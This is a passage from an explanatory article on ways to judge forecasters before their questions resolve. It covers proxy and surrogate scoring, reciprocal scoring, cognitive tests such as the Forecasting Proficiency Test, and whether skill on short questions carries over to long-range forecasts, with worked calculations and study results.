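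The proxy score puts two forecasts in the right order as long as the crowd's forecast is on the correct side of their midpoint, which here is 70%. If the crowd's forecast had been 72%, Anna would have come out ahead even though the crowd would still have been eight points off. When two forecasts are close together, a much smaller crowd error can reverse their order.

Over many questions, the expected proxy score depends on how the forecaster's errors relate to the crowd's, with both measured from the true probability:

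expected proxy score = forecaster's average squared error + crowd's average squared error − 2 × average product of the two errors

Because of the last term, forecasters score better when they make the same mistakes as the crowd. Suppose the crowd is typically off by 10 points, Anna by 10 and Ben by 15. If both forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the crowd's, Anna scores 0.0100 and Ben 0.0175, so Anna correctly ranks first. If Anna's errors are unrelated to the crowd's while Ben's still have a correlation of 0.5, Anna scores 0.0200 and Ben wrongly ranks first.

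Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, prove that scoring a forecast by its squared distance from a proxy is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true probability, whatever that probability is. The outcome itself is an unbiased proxy, but an extremely noisy one. Scoring against a crowd instead of outcomes therefore involves less luck but more bias.

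### Building a better consensus

A simple average of forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, because each person has only part of the evidence. Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that is equally likely to be biased 80% towards heads or 80% towards tails. Two people each privately see a different toss, and both tosses land heads. Each person should give the next toss a 68% chance of heads, so their average is also 68%, but someone who had seen both tosses would say 76%. If the two people had seen the same toss, 68% would be right.

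Their proxy therefore pushes the average forecast m away from 50%:

c = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²)

This turns 70% into 84%, and 60% into 69%. In the earlier example, the adjustment would bring the crowd almost to the 70% midpoint, but Ben would still be slightly ahead. The exponent of 2 had worked well in earlier seasons of the Good Judgment Project. The best value depends on how much evidence the forecasters share.

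Another version, the expected Brier score, averages the two scores a forecast could receive, weighted by the crowd's probability:

expected Brier score = c(q − 1)² + (1 − c)q² = (q − c)² + c(1 − c)

*Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho) gives the example of a student who puts the chance of finishing a dissertation by the end of the year at 15%, while a crowd of experts puts it at 25%. The student's squared distance from the crowd is 0.01, and the expected Brier score, if the crowd's probability is correct, is 0.1975. The two measures rank people identically if everyone answers the same questions at the same time. If people answer different questions, the squared distance is usually fairer, because it leaves out the part of the expected Brier score that comes from each question's uncertainty.

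The expected Brier score is useful when only some questions have resolved, because it can remove the bias in early results. In the earlier example, 100 events each had a 30% chance of happening within five years. Scoring only the seven or so that happen in the first year favours the forecaster who wrongly said 60% over the one who correctly said 30%. By the end of that year, a calibrated consensus on the other 93 would have fallen to about 25%. Scoring those 93 against the consensus, and the seven against their outcomes, gives averages of 0.21 for the accurate forecaster and 0.30 for the other, the same scores they should expect after the full five years.

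### How well proxy scores identify good forecasters

Witkowski and colleagues tested their method on the Good Judgment Project's third season. They used forecasts from the first week of each of 98 questions and compared 210 pairs of people who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they picked a winner by proxy score on up to 30 questions, then checked who had the better Brier score on 30 others.

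The forecaster with the better proxy score on 30 questions also won on the other set 65% of the time. Choosing by outcomes instead raised this to 71%. Luck also affects who wins on the second set, so both figures understate the chance of choosing the better forecaster. If one set of 30 outcomes identifies the better forecaster with probability k, two such sets agree with probability k² + (1 − k)². Setting this equal to 0.71 gives k = 82%, and a similar calculation gives 73% for proxy scores. Both estimates are probably a little high, because the calculation treats every pair of forecasters as equally easy to tell apart.

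With up to four questions, proxy scores did slightly better than outcomes. From five questions on, the proxy scores improved more slowly, as one would expect of a measure that is less affected by luck but has some bias.

Two other studies report correlations between proxy scores and Brier scores.

| Forecasts scored | Correlation on the same questions | Correlation on other questions |
|---|---|---|
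| Good Judgment Project, all forecasts | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Good Judgment Project, first forecast on each question | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 175 people, 11 events | 0.66 | about 0.44 |

The Good Judgment Project figures come from Atanasov and Himmelstein, who compared each forecast with the consensus on the same day. They analysed the same 515 people whose outcome-based scores had a reliability of 0.74. The figures for first forecasts are the most relevant to anyone who needs to judge forecasters quickly, since those scores are available within days of a question opening.

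Proxy scores on the 21 or so questions in each half had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on the other half. By the Spearman–Brown formula, outcomes on about seven questions would have predicted that accuracy equally well. For proxy scores on first forecasts, the equivalent was about four questions. Even with an unlimited number of questions, proxy scores would predict accuracy only about as well as outcomes on 11 questions, because the crowd's bias doesn't average out. These estimates are rough, partly because related questions fell into both halves.

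The third row comes from *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023). In the experiment, people forecast the same events five times at three-week intervals, so nobody could gain by choosing easy questions or waiting for news. The events included the 2020 US presidential election, share prices and COVID-19 cases. To test whether proxy scores predicted accuracy on other events, the researchers divided the 11 events into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. The proxy scores predicted accuracy almost as well as Brier scores from the same few events did.

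That comparison partly reflects how little anyone can learn from five or six outcomes. If a few of the 11 events had turned out differently, forecasters closer to the crowd might have scored worse.

### Correcting for a biased crowd

Surrogate scoring tries to estimate the crowd's errors and remove their effect. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, start by turning another person's forecast into a simulated outcome z. If that person said 70%, z is "yes" with probability 0.7. Let e₁ be the chance that z is "no" when the event happens, and e₀ the chance that z is "yes" when it doesn't. If S₁ and S₀ are the Brier scores that the forecast would get if the event happened or didn't, the surrogate score is

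if z is "yes": [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

if z is "no": [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

A forecast of 80% has S₁ = 0.04 and S₀ = 0.64. If e₁ = 0.3 and e₀ = 0.1, its surrogate score is −0.26 when z is "yes" and 0.74 when z is "no". When the event happens, these scores have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so they average 0.04. When it doesn't, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, and the average is 0.64. These averages equal S₁ and S₀, the scores the forecaster would get if the judge knew the outcome.

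The error rates can be estimated without any outcomes. Across many questions, the judge measures how often one person's simulated answer is "yes", how often two people's both are, and how often three people's all are. If r is the proportion of events that happen, then

one "yes": r(1 − e₁) + (1 − r)e₀

two: r(1 − e₁)² + (1 − r)e₀²

three: r(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − r)e₀³

Three measurements narrow the three unknowns to two mirror-image solutions that fit equally well. To choose between them, the judge must know whether more than half of the events happen.

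The method requires people's information to be independent given the outcome. If everyone reads the same misleading article, their agreement will look like evidence of accuracy. The error rates must also be the same across questions. The method would not help Anna in the earlier example if every question were like that one, because a crowd that always says 60% provides no information about which events will happen. In that case, e₀ and e₁ add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero. The correction also increases the effect of luck on scores, because it widens the gap between the two possible scores, from 0.60 to 1.00 in the worked example.

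Liu and colleagues tested surrogate scoring on 14 datasets from the Good Judgment Project, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and a series of quizzes. Its correlation with the Brier score on the same questions was above 0.8 in nine datasets, and proxy scoring reached that level in fewer. Of the 10% of people with the best surrogate scores, 40% really were in the top 10%, compared with 10% under random selection. But when each question had only four or five answers, proxy scoring exceeded 0.8 in more datasets than surrogate scoring did.

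The main analysis used people's last forecasts before a question closed, but correlations fell only slightly when Liu and colleagues used first forecasts. In the seven datasets from forecasting tournaments, the majority was right on 86% to 96% of the questions, so agreeing with others was a good strategy. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a harder application, in which people forecast whether scientific findings would hold up if someone repeated the studies. Most of those questions had no known outcome, so the organisers could not confirm that they had found the real experts.

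### Counting how often people agree

Kurvers and colleagues proposed a simpler measure in 2019 that needs only yes-or-no answers. It counts any forecast above 50% as "yes" and any below as "no", then calculates how often a person agrees with each of the others. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that its rank correlation with accuracy on the same questions ranged from 0.56 to 0.84 in four datasets. When people give probabilities, the measure loses information because it treats 51% and 99% as the same answer.

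In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier use simulations to examine when agreement indicates competence. If people answer independently and have no shared bias, groups whose answers are closer together are more competent on average. This link ranges from very weak to very strong, depending on how much competence varies. When everyone is about equally competent, being in the minority is mostly bad luck. Agreement is therefore likely to be more informative in an open crowd than among superforecasters.

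### Asking people to predict other forecasters

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters know they will be scored against other people's forecasts, so they try to predict those forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and rewarding each person for being close to the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth should do the same.

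In an experiment on reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten forecasting questions. One group earned more for accuracy, another for matching a separate panel of superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. This shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to forecast well, but not that the best reciprocal scorers are the best forecasters. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, also points out that the experiment didn't test two groups predicting each other.

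In *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, Helmer, Zhu and colleagues asked people to make their own forecasts and to predict what average forecasters and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted others' forecasts well also tended to make more accurate forecasts of their own.

Reciprocal scoring can be used on questions that no outcome will ever settle. In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked superforecasters to predict each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Nobody can observe these effects directly, because that would require seeing the death toll both with and without each policy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends the method for long-range scenarios for a similar reason.

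In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, participants give their own answer and estimate how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than participants predicted. If 40% answer "yes" but the average prediction was 25%, the method rewards "yes" even though it is the minority answer. People who know a surprising fact often also know that most others will get it wrong, so the method can favour an informed minority. Participants have to give an additional answer to every question, and they may find the reward hard to understand.

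### Scoring against later market prices

A later price can include information that was not available when the forecast was made. In the example with Anna at 80% and Ben at 60%, Ben scores better against the current price. If the price later rises above 70% as others discover what Anna knew, she will score better against the new price, before the outcome is known.

Waiting longer before taking the market price also adds more luck to the score. If a calibrated price starts at p, the squares of its changes up to the outcome add up to p(1 − p) on average. If news arrives steadily, a tenth of that total builds up in the first tenth of a question's life. For Anna and Ben's 50% events, scoring 40 year-long questions against the price after five weeks would then give the same confidence as scoring 400 after a year. This works only if five weeks are long enough for the price to reflect what the better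 forecaster knew.

Copying the market also earns a good score, as entrants on ForecastBench found. To show that a forecaster added something, the judge should compare the forecast with the price m at the time it was made:

lead over the market = (m − c)² − (q − c)²

Suppose the price was 60%, the forecaster said 70% and the price later reached 68%. The forecaster's lead is (0.60 − 0.68)² − (0.70 − 0.68)² = 0.006. Someone who copied the market would have a lead of zero. A consistent lead over many questions is evidence that the forecaster anticipated news or noticed mistakes before others did. It could also mean that the forecaster moved the price, by trading or by publishing the forecast.

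Prices on distant events may be a less reliable benchmark because small errors in them can last. A trader who corrects such an error in a ten-year contract may have to tie up money for a decade to profit from it. Witkowski and colleagues' definition allows scoring against a later consensus, but their test and the Good Judgment Project correlations used a consensus from about the same time as the forecasts, so these results provide little evidence about how much waiting would help.

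### Objections

Forecasters who can see the consensus can copy it and get an excellent proxy score without any skill. An organiser can reduce this by hiding the crowd's forecast until people have answered and by leaving each person's forecast out of the consensus used to score them, but people can still guess what the crowd will say. The Good Judgment Project scored people on outcomes, and closeness to the crowd might be a worse sign of skill if people were scored on it. Still, there is some evidence that scoring people against a consensus encourages accuracy. Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment on unlikely events in which people scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on outcomes, and more accurate than those with no incentive.

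Rewarding agreement also discourages people from using private information. Lehmann's example is a game that rewards two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx" rather than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make truly private information rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. The reply is weaker for rarer insights. If each person's chance is 1%, the whole team misses the article 61% of the time.

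Forecasters could also coordinate on an answer unrelated to the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who receive a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all do careful research and say 500 million, but they would earn just as much by all saying zero. If everyone knows that at least one of them will research the question honestly, the others' best strategy is to do the same, assuming that careful researchers would reach the same answer.

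An organiser can also pay people only for accuracy on questions that resolve. Lehmann notes that a proper score still rewards honesty if there is only some chance that the judge will apply it. Forecasters who don't know which questions will resolve therefore have a reason to answer them all honestly. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers without outcomes and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet in science, policy or business.

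The last objection is that proxy scores are better at finding bad forecasters than at finding the best ones. Himmelstein and colleagues found this in their data, and the formula for the expected proxy score explains it. If the crowd is typically off by 10 points, a perfect forecaster scores 0.01 and someone who copies the crowd scores zero. Someone who is off by 30 points scores at least 0.04, even if they always err in the same direction as the crowd.

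For many purposes, it is enough to exclude the bad forecasters. In the same experiment, the person with the best proxy score was about as accurate as the average of a much larger group. That person might have been lucky, so Himmelstein and colleagues also drew people at random from the top 50 proxy scorers. Selecting people this way still had a clear benefit, mostly because they made fewer large errors.

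### Which method to use

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Many people have answered independently, and the judge wants a shortlist | Squared distance from the consensus |
| Some questions have resolved and others are still open | Outcomes for the first group, expected Brier score for the second |
| There are many similar questions, each with many independent answers, and the crowd may be biased | Surrogate scoring |
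| People have only answered yes or no | Agreement with others |
| Skilled forecasters are answering questions that will resolve too late or never | Reciprocal scoring |
| Most people may be wrong, but an informed minority may know that | Bayesian truth serum |
| An active market exists, and news is likely to arrive soon | Later price, with the forecast compared to the earlier price |

Once a question resolves, its outcome should replace its proxy score. When Atanasov and Himmelstein combined several predictors of accuracy, proxy scores on resolved questions added nothing useful beyond the outcomes, but those on unresolved questions still helped predict who would do well on them.

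None of these methods is a safe way to reject someone who regularly disagrees with the crowd. A poor proxy score could mean that this person is often wrong or that they know something others don't. If the judge has room to keep a few such people on the shortlist, they can eventually tell which it was by scoring the forecasts against actual outcomes.

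## What tests and behaviour reveal before any question resolves

A judge can learn something about forecasters without outcomes or a crowd to compare them with. On the first day, forecasters can take reasoning tests, answer questions about politics and list their qualifications. Within a few weeks, they will also have revised some forecasts and explained their reasoning. A few of these measures predict accuracy on other questions moderately well, but some obvious ones, such as an advanced degree, hardly predict it.

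### What predicted accuracy in the Good Judgment Project

Atanasov and Himmelstein calculated many of these measures for the same 515 forecasters they had used to test proxy scores. They measured how people behaved on a random half of their questions and how accurate they were on the other half. In the table, a positive correlation means people who scored higher on the measure were more accurate. The last column gives the number of resolved questions that would have predicted accuracy as well as the measure did, estimated with the Spearman–Brown formula as before.

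| Measure | When it is available | Correlation with accuracy on other questions | Equivalent resolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making small updates | After some weeks | 0.45 | 3 |
| Updating often | After some weeks | 0.32 | 1 |
| Reasoning tests | First day | 0.27 | 1 |
| First forecasts far from 50% | First days | 0.15 | Under 1 |
| Political knowledge test | First day | 0.10 | Under 1 |
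| Open-mindedness questionnaire | First day | 0.10 | Under 1 |
| Advanced degree | First day | About 0 | None |
| Rating oneself an expert | First days | 0 | None |

Proxy scores were the strongest early signal, with a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.45 means that whichever of two people scores better on the measure is also more accurate about 65% of the time. With a correlation of 0.27, this happens 59% of the time.

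Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 40% and end at 60%. Anna passes through 45% and 52%, so her average update is about 7 points. Ben jumps to 80% and then returns to 60%, so his average is 30 points. A large update can be the right response to big news, but people who make large updates on most questions may be starting from careless forecasts or overreacting to what they read.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), an earlier study of the project by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, reports a stronger correlation of 0.49 for frequent updating, and one of 0.30 for time spent on the site. It used different seasons and slightly different rules for including people. Answering more questions went with slightly worse accuracy, with a correlation of −0.25 in Atanasov and Himmelstein's data. Effort seems to be a better sign of skill when people spend it on following their questions than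 when they spread it over more of them.

These measures overlap, so a judge cannot just add them up. For example, people who made small updates also tended to stay close to the crowd. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore put the measures into a regression that drops any predictor that adds too little. Before any outcomes were available, proxy scores had the most weight, followed by how far first forecasts were from 50%. The updating measures still helped, but reasoning tests added very little, and political knowledge, open-mindedness, education and self-rated expertise added nothing. The result for first forecasts may depend on the crowd's probabilities being too close to 50%, which would have given bolder people an advantage that the proxy score missed.

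In an informal poll of 30 Twitter users on which of these measures best predicts accuracy, 40% chose open-mindedness and fewer than 20% chose the correct answer, the size of updates. Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts had popularised a related idea, that "foxes", who draw on many perspectives, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Among those experts, being a fox had a correlation of 0.35 with calibration. In the Good Judgment Project, its correlation with accuracy was only 0.08, which was not statistically significant.

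### Coherence and written reasoning

Forecasts are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives "yes" a 70% chance and "no" a 50% chance is being incoherent. One way to measure the incoherence is by the distance to the nearest coherent answer, here 60% and 40%. The Good Judgment Project could not use this measure because its website forced probabilities to add up to 100%.

In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that measures coherence separately from any tournament by testing how well people understand and apply probability. In the experiment that also tested proxy scores, the 18-question version had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy and a nine-question version had 0.39, but both figures depend on only 11 outcomes.

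Written explanations also contain useful clues. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected results from two sets of forecasters whose explanations other researchers had analysed.

| Feature of the explanation | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mentions how similar cases turned out | 0.18 and 0.32 |
| Weighs opposing considerations | 0.20 and 0.28 |
| Length in words | 0.12 and 0.22 |
| Focuses on the future | −0.09 and −0.21 |

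Zong, Ritter and Hovy studied 55,099 forecasts with written explanations by 2,284 people on GJ Open in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020). The 500 most accurate people averaged 69 words and punctuation marks per explanation, compared with 47 for the 500 least accurate. The more accurate group also expressed more uncertainty, quoted outside sources more often, used less emotional language and wrote more about the past.

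Zong and colleagues then trained language models to tell the two groups apart from their writing alone. The models were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the groups grew to 1,000 each, which brought in forecasters closer to average, the best result was 65%. Phrases such as "it is likely" and "based on the" pointed to good forecasters, while "it will be" pointed to bad ones.

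Most people in both groups had made only about nine explained forecasts, so luck partly determined who counted as good. The models may also have learned which opinions happened to be right on these questions, since different people's explanations covered the same events. And the signs of skill may vary by subject. Zong and colleagues found that in financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings, expressions of uncertainty were associated with lower accuracy.

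### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues first released in 2024, combines short cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. The latest version takes one hour and explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy across a wide range of events.

That percentage describes differences between people, not the share of questions they get right. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.87 between test scores and accuracy. If both are normally distributed, the higher scorer of two people picked at random would be the more accurate about 83% of the time.

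Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, revised in 2025, describe the data behind the project. A pilot study recruited 170 people on Facebook, and the main study had 1,194 participants. Both used a set of tasks that produced 20 scores and took about 103 minutes in total. They included:

- denominator neglect, the mistake of treating 9 chances in 100 as better than 1 in 10 because 9 is the larger number
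- Bayesian updating, or revising a probability correctly when new evidence arrives
- cognitive reflection, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer
- number series and visual patterns to complete
- tests of vocabulary, numeracy, graph reading and coherence

In the main study, the cognitive tasks alone had a correlation of 0.67 with accuracy, so they explained about 45% of the variance. The real forecasting questions probably account for much of the difference between 45% and 75%, though the two figures may not use exactly the same accuracy scores. In an earlier version, the whole test explained just over 60% and the cognitive tasks about 40%. Sensitivity to base rates (how often something usually happens) and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers accounted for general intelligence.

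The real questions take only minutes to answer, but a judge must wait for them to resolve, which took a month or more in the earlier version. So only the weaker, cognitive part of the result is available on the first day.

One real question asked how much US food prices would rise over the 12 months to May 2024. Instead of one probability, people gave a rising series of values that showed how likely they thought different results were. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, explain how to compare errors on questions with different units:

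scaled error = (forecast − result) / standard deviation of the quantity's past values

If food inflation has a historical standard deviation of 2 points, a forecast that is 1 point too high has a scaled error of 0.5. A numerical result also gives more information than a yes-or-no outcome, because it shows how far off each forecast was. This may be one reason a short test can do so well.

The correlation of 0.67 for cognitive tasks is much higher than the 0.27 for reasoning tests in the Good Judgment Project. The newer study used more tests, and its participants all answered the same forecasting questions. Those questions were about numbers that change over time, so they resemble the cognitive tasks more than a question about a coup would. People who were confused or not trying would also do badly on both the tasks and the forecasts, which raises the correlation. The 75% figure may therefore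 be lower for experienced volunteers answering yes-or-no questions about world politics.

### Finding the very best

Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the test's 75th percentile. If 20 of 1,000 applicants were at superforecaster level, keeping the top 250 scorers would retain about 13 of them while removing three quarters of the applicants. But about 237 of the people kept would be below that level, and about seven who had reached it would be rejected.

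The top 20% of test takers made forecasts about as accurate as those of superforecasters. This could mean that this ability is more common than the project's 2% cut-off implies. It could also mean that a short test gives superforecasters little chance to do the research and frequent updating that helped them in a long tournament.

The test is better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the cognitive tasks provided more information about people of below-average ability. Many good forecasters get nearly everything right on an easy task, so it cannot separate them. The researchers also capped scores on each task at the highest score from the pilot study.

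### Choosing the next task

Adaptive testing tries to save time by choosing each task based on how the person has done so far. Someone who has failed several easy tasks will probably fail a hard one too, so giving it to them reveals little about their ability.

Merkle and colleagues used an item response model, which estimates people's ability and each task's properties together, to calculate how much information a task provides about people at each level of ability. More information means a smaller margin of error:

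standard error of estimated ability = 1 / √(total information)

If the tasks so far provide 4 units of information, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.5. A task that adds 5 units reduces it to 0.33. Everyone starts with the task that is most informative about an average person. The computer then estimates their ability, picks the most informative remaining task for someone at that level, and repeats. It can also choose tasks by information per minute.

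Choosing tasks by information per minute saved a lot of time in the pilot study.

| Tasks | Approximate time | Correlation with forecasting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative per minute | 17 minutes | 0.61 |
| The same, plus two longer pattern tasks | 38 minutes | 0.67 |
| All tasks | 103 minutes | 0.70 |

To test the adaptive procedure, Merkle and colleagues replayed the results of 146 people as if the computer had been choosing their tasks. Scores on the denominator neglect task, which takes two or three minutes, already correlated above 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. The correlation stopped improving noticeably after about an hour of testing.

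However, the computer chose nearly the same order for everyone, so most of the saving came from dropping slow or uninformative tasks. A judge could get much of the benefit by giving everybody the same short list. One task that added little consisted of general knowledge questions, some with no correct answer, to test whether people would skip those. In an earlier study that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite, a measure based on the same idea correlated at 0.46 with accuracy, so a measure that works well in one study may not in another.

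### Combining a test with a growing record

Once questions start to resolve, a judge can treat the test as a first estimate of skill and let the record gradually replace it. Let t be a person's test score and y their observed lead over the crowd. Measure t in standard deviations of test scores and y in standard deviations of true skill. If v is the test's correlation with skill and r is the reliability of the record, then

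weight on the record, w = (1 − v²) / [(1 − v²) + (1 − r)/r]

estimated skill = w × y + (1 − w) × v × t

Here 1 − v² is the variance in skill that the test doesn't explain, and (1 − r)/r is the variance of the luck in the record. If the test is useless, v is zero and w equals r, which gives the same shrinkage towards the average as before.

Suppose the test has a correlation of 0.5 with skill. Anna scores two standard deviations above average on it, but her forecasts turn out only as good as the crowd's. Ben has an average test score, but his record is one standard deviation better than the crowd's. The table uses the reliabilities from random halves of the Good Judgment Project and assumes both leads stay the same throughout.

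| Resolved questions | Reliability of the record | Weight on the record | Anna's estimated skill | Ben's estimated skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 83% | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Before any questions resolve, there is a 79% chance that Anna is the better forecaster. After ten have resolved, Anna and Ben are equally likely to be better, and after 50 there is a 91% chance that Ben is.

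The answer depends heavily on the record's reliability. If a record of 50 questions had a reliability of only 0.40, similar to the correlation between successive seasons, its weight would be 9% after ten questions and 33% after 50. Anna would then stay ahead until about 100 questions had resolved. A stronger test also matters for longer. With the original reliabilities, if a test explained 75% of the variance in skill, the record's weight would be 25% after ten questions and 62% after 50.

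Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that in two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, intelligence tests generally helped predict accuracy when few questions had resolved, but past accuracy became the better predictor as more did. In the Good Judgment Project, Atanasov and Himmelstein's regression dropped the reasoning tests once about half of the questions had resolved.

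A test also can't show who will go on to forecast. In the competition's first season, 1,939 volunteers completed a set of tests and questionnaires that took 51 minutes on average, but only 559 of them made forecasts.

### Selected groups and rewarded measures

A measure that works in a broad population can become much weaker in a group that has already passed some kind of selection. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of a tournament that admits only people with an IQ above 140. IQ would probably have little correlation with accuracy there, because everyone's IQ would be similar. Statisticians call this range restriction. If u is the standard deviation of test scores in the selected group divided by that in the whole population, the correlation becomes

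vu / √(1 − v² + v²u²)

If a test has a correlation of 0.67 in the whole population, the correlation falls to about 0.39 among the top 20% of scorers and 0.29 among the top 2%. Reasoning ability may therefore matter to forecasting even if the correlation is low among superforecasters, but a judge choosing between superforecasters will learn less from such a test.

Noise in the accuracy scores also lowers correlations. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a number series test had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy among the first season's volunteers and 0.30 among the second season's Mechanical Turk workers. The accuracy scores had reliabilities of 0.36 and 0.54 respectively. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the reliability gives 0.25 and 0.41, so noise explains part of the relative gap. Range restriction among the volunteers might explain some of the rest. Correlations also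 depend on the topic being forecast. *Predicting progress* reports that fluid intelligence was of limited help in a three-year tournament in which 520 people forecast trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels.

Measures can also stop working once people know a judge is using them. Questionnaires are the easiest to manipulate, because anyone who has read about foxes and hedgehogs knows which answers look good. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise observing what people do instead of asking them to describe themselves.

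Behaviour is harder to fake, but it can be faked. Suppose news raises the best available probability from 30% to 80%. A forecaster who moves there in five daily steps of 10 points will look like a careful, frequent updater, while someone who moves at once will look erratic. Yet the gradual updater's forecasts will be too low for the first four days, which adds an average of 0.075 to their expected Brier score over those days. A judge who rewarded small updates would therefore favour worse forecasts. It is safer to reward accuracy alone and use behaviour only to decide whose forecasts to trust until the questions resolve.

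AI makes tests and written explanations easier to fake. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, August 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament. An applicant working at home could ask such a system to complete the reasoning tasks, make the forecasts and write a thoughtful explanation of each. That may not matter to a judge who only wants good forecasts, but a judge who wants to know how well the applicant forecasts without help has to supervise the test.

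## Whether accuracy on short questions shows skill on long ones

Nearly all the evidence about good forecasters concerns questions that resolve within about a year, but people often want to use it to decide whose forecasts about the next 25 or 75 years to trust. There is reasonable evidence that people who forecast well one or two years ahead also tend to do better three to five years ahead. There is little evidence beyond five years, and the main study that reaches 25 years covers fewer than 50 forecasters and two subjects.

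### What the inference assumes

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, makes the usual argument that because forecasting skill seems to carry over from one topic to another, one might expect it to carry over from short questions to long ones. It adds that the strength of this correlation still needs investigating.

The argument assumes that both kinds of question need the same abilities. Short questions often reward people for expecting little to change. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each year. On a one-year question, someone who says 0% does worse than someone who says 1% by only 0.0001 on the Brier score, and a judge would need about 3,100 independent questions to detect the difference. If the yearly risk f stays the same, the chance that the event happens within T years is

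1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% yearly risk adds up to 53% over 75 years. A forecaster who says 0% for a single year and still says 0% for the 75 years has an expected Brier score 0.28 worse on the long question than one who says 53%. This forecaster's long-range forecasts would be useless, but a short record would hardly ever reveal the error.

Similar evidence also has to be available for short and long questions. In the Good Judgment Project, people who made small, frequent updates were more accurate, so the project partly measured how well they followed the news. Updating can't help with a single forecast made 25 years in advance. Anyone judging long-range skill should therefore give more weight to people's first forecasts on each question than to their last. The world may also change so much that lessons from one period no longer apply in the next. *When decay meets stakes* reports Vivalt and Bernard's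 argument that such shifts weaken any chain of inferences across time. Vivalt found that the effects of welfare programmes in one setting were a limited guide to their effects in another.

Even a forecaster with the right abilities needs events that are predictable enough for skill to matter. Suppose the best obtainable probability for each question in a set of 25-year questions is either 15% or 25%. Someone who says 20% every time is only five percentage points off on each, and it would take about 2,000 independent questions to show that a forecaster who always gave the best obtainable probability was better.

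### From one year to five

The best-known evidence that accuracy on short questions carries over to long ones comes from Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that Tetlock asked people to rate how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Forecasts one or two years ahead counted as short-term, and those three to five years ahead usually counted as long-term, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*.

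The correlation between people's short-term and long-term scores was 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. If scores are normally distributed, the person with the better short-term score in any pair also has the better long-term score about 68% of the time for calibration and 65% for discrimination. According to a summary of the study by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, the better short-term forecasters also did better outside their own fields.

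Luck in both sets of scores lowers these correlations, so they could understate how far skill transfers. But they could also overstate it, because Tetlock asked for short-term and long-term forecasts about the same countries. A coup in the first year could affect how both forecasts turned out, and somebody who expected it, for good or bad reasons, would score better on both.

Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Open Philanthropy looked at the scores and found a smaller decline than it had expected from that phrase. Whatever its size, a decline in everyone's accuracy doesn't show whether the people who do best on short questions also do best on long ones.

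A few of the Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for more than a year. Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart from the project's unpublished final report that shows how well forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance, while superforecasters did much better. The superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. This is encouraging, although questions that stay open for a year may differ from shorter ones in other ways.

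### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, also tried to learn from old long-range forecasts, with little success. Many were too vague to judge. For example, forecasters in 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define "reliable". Few forecasters gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their accuracy against.

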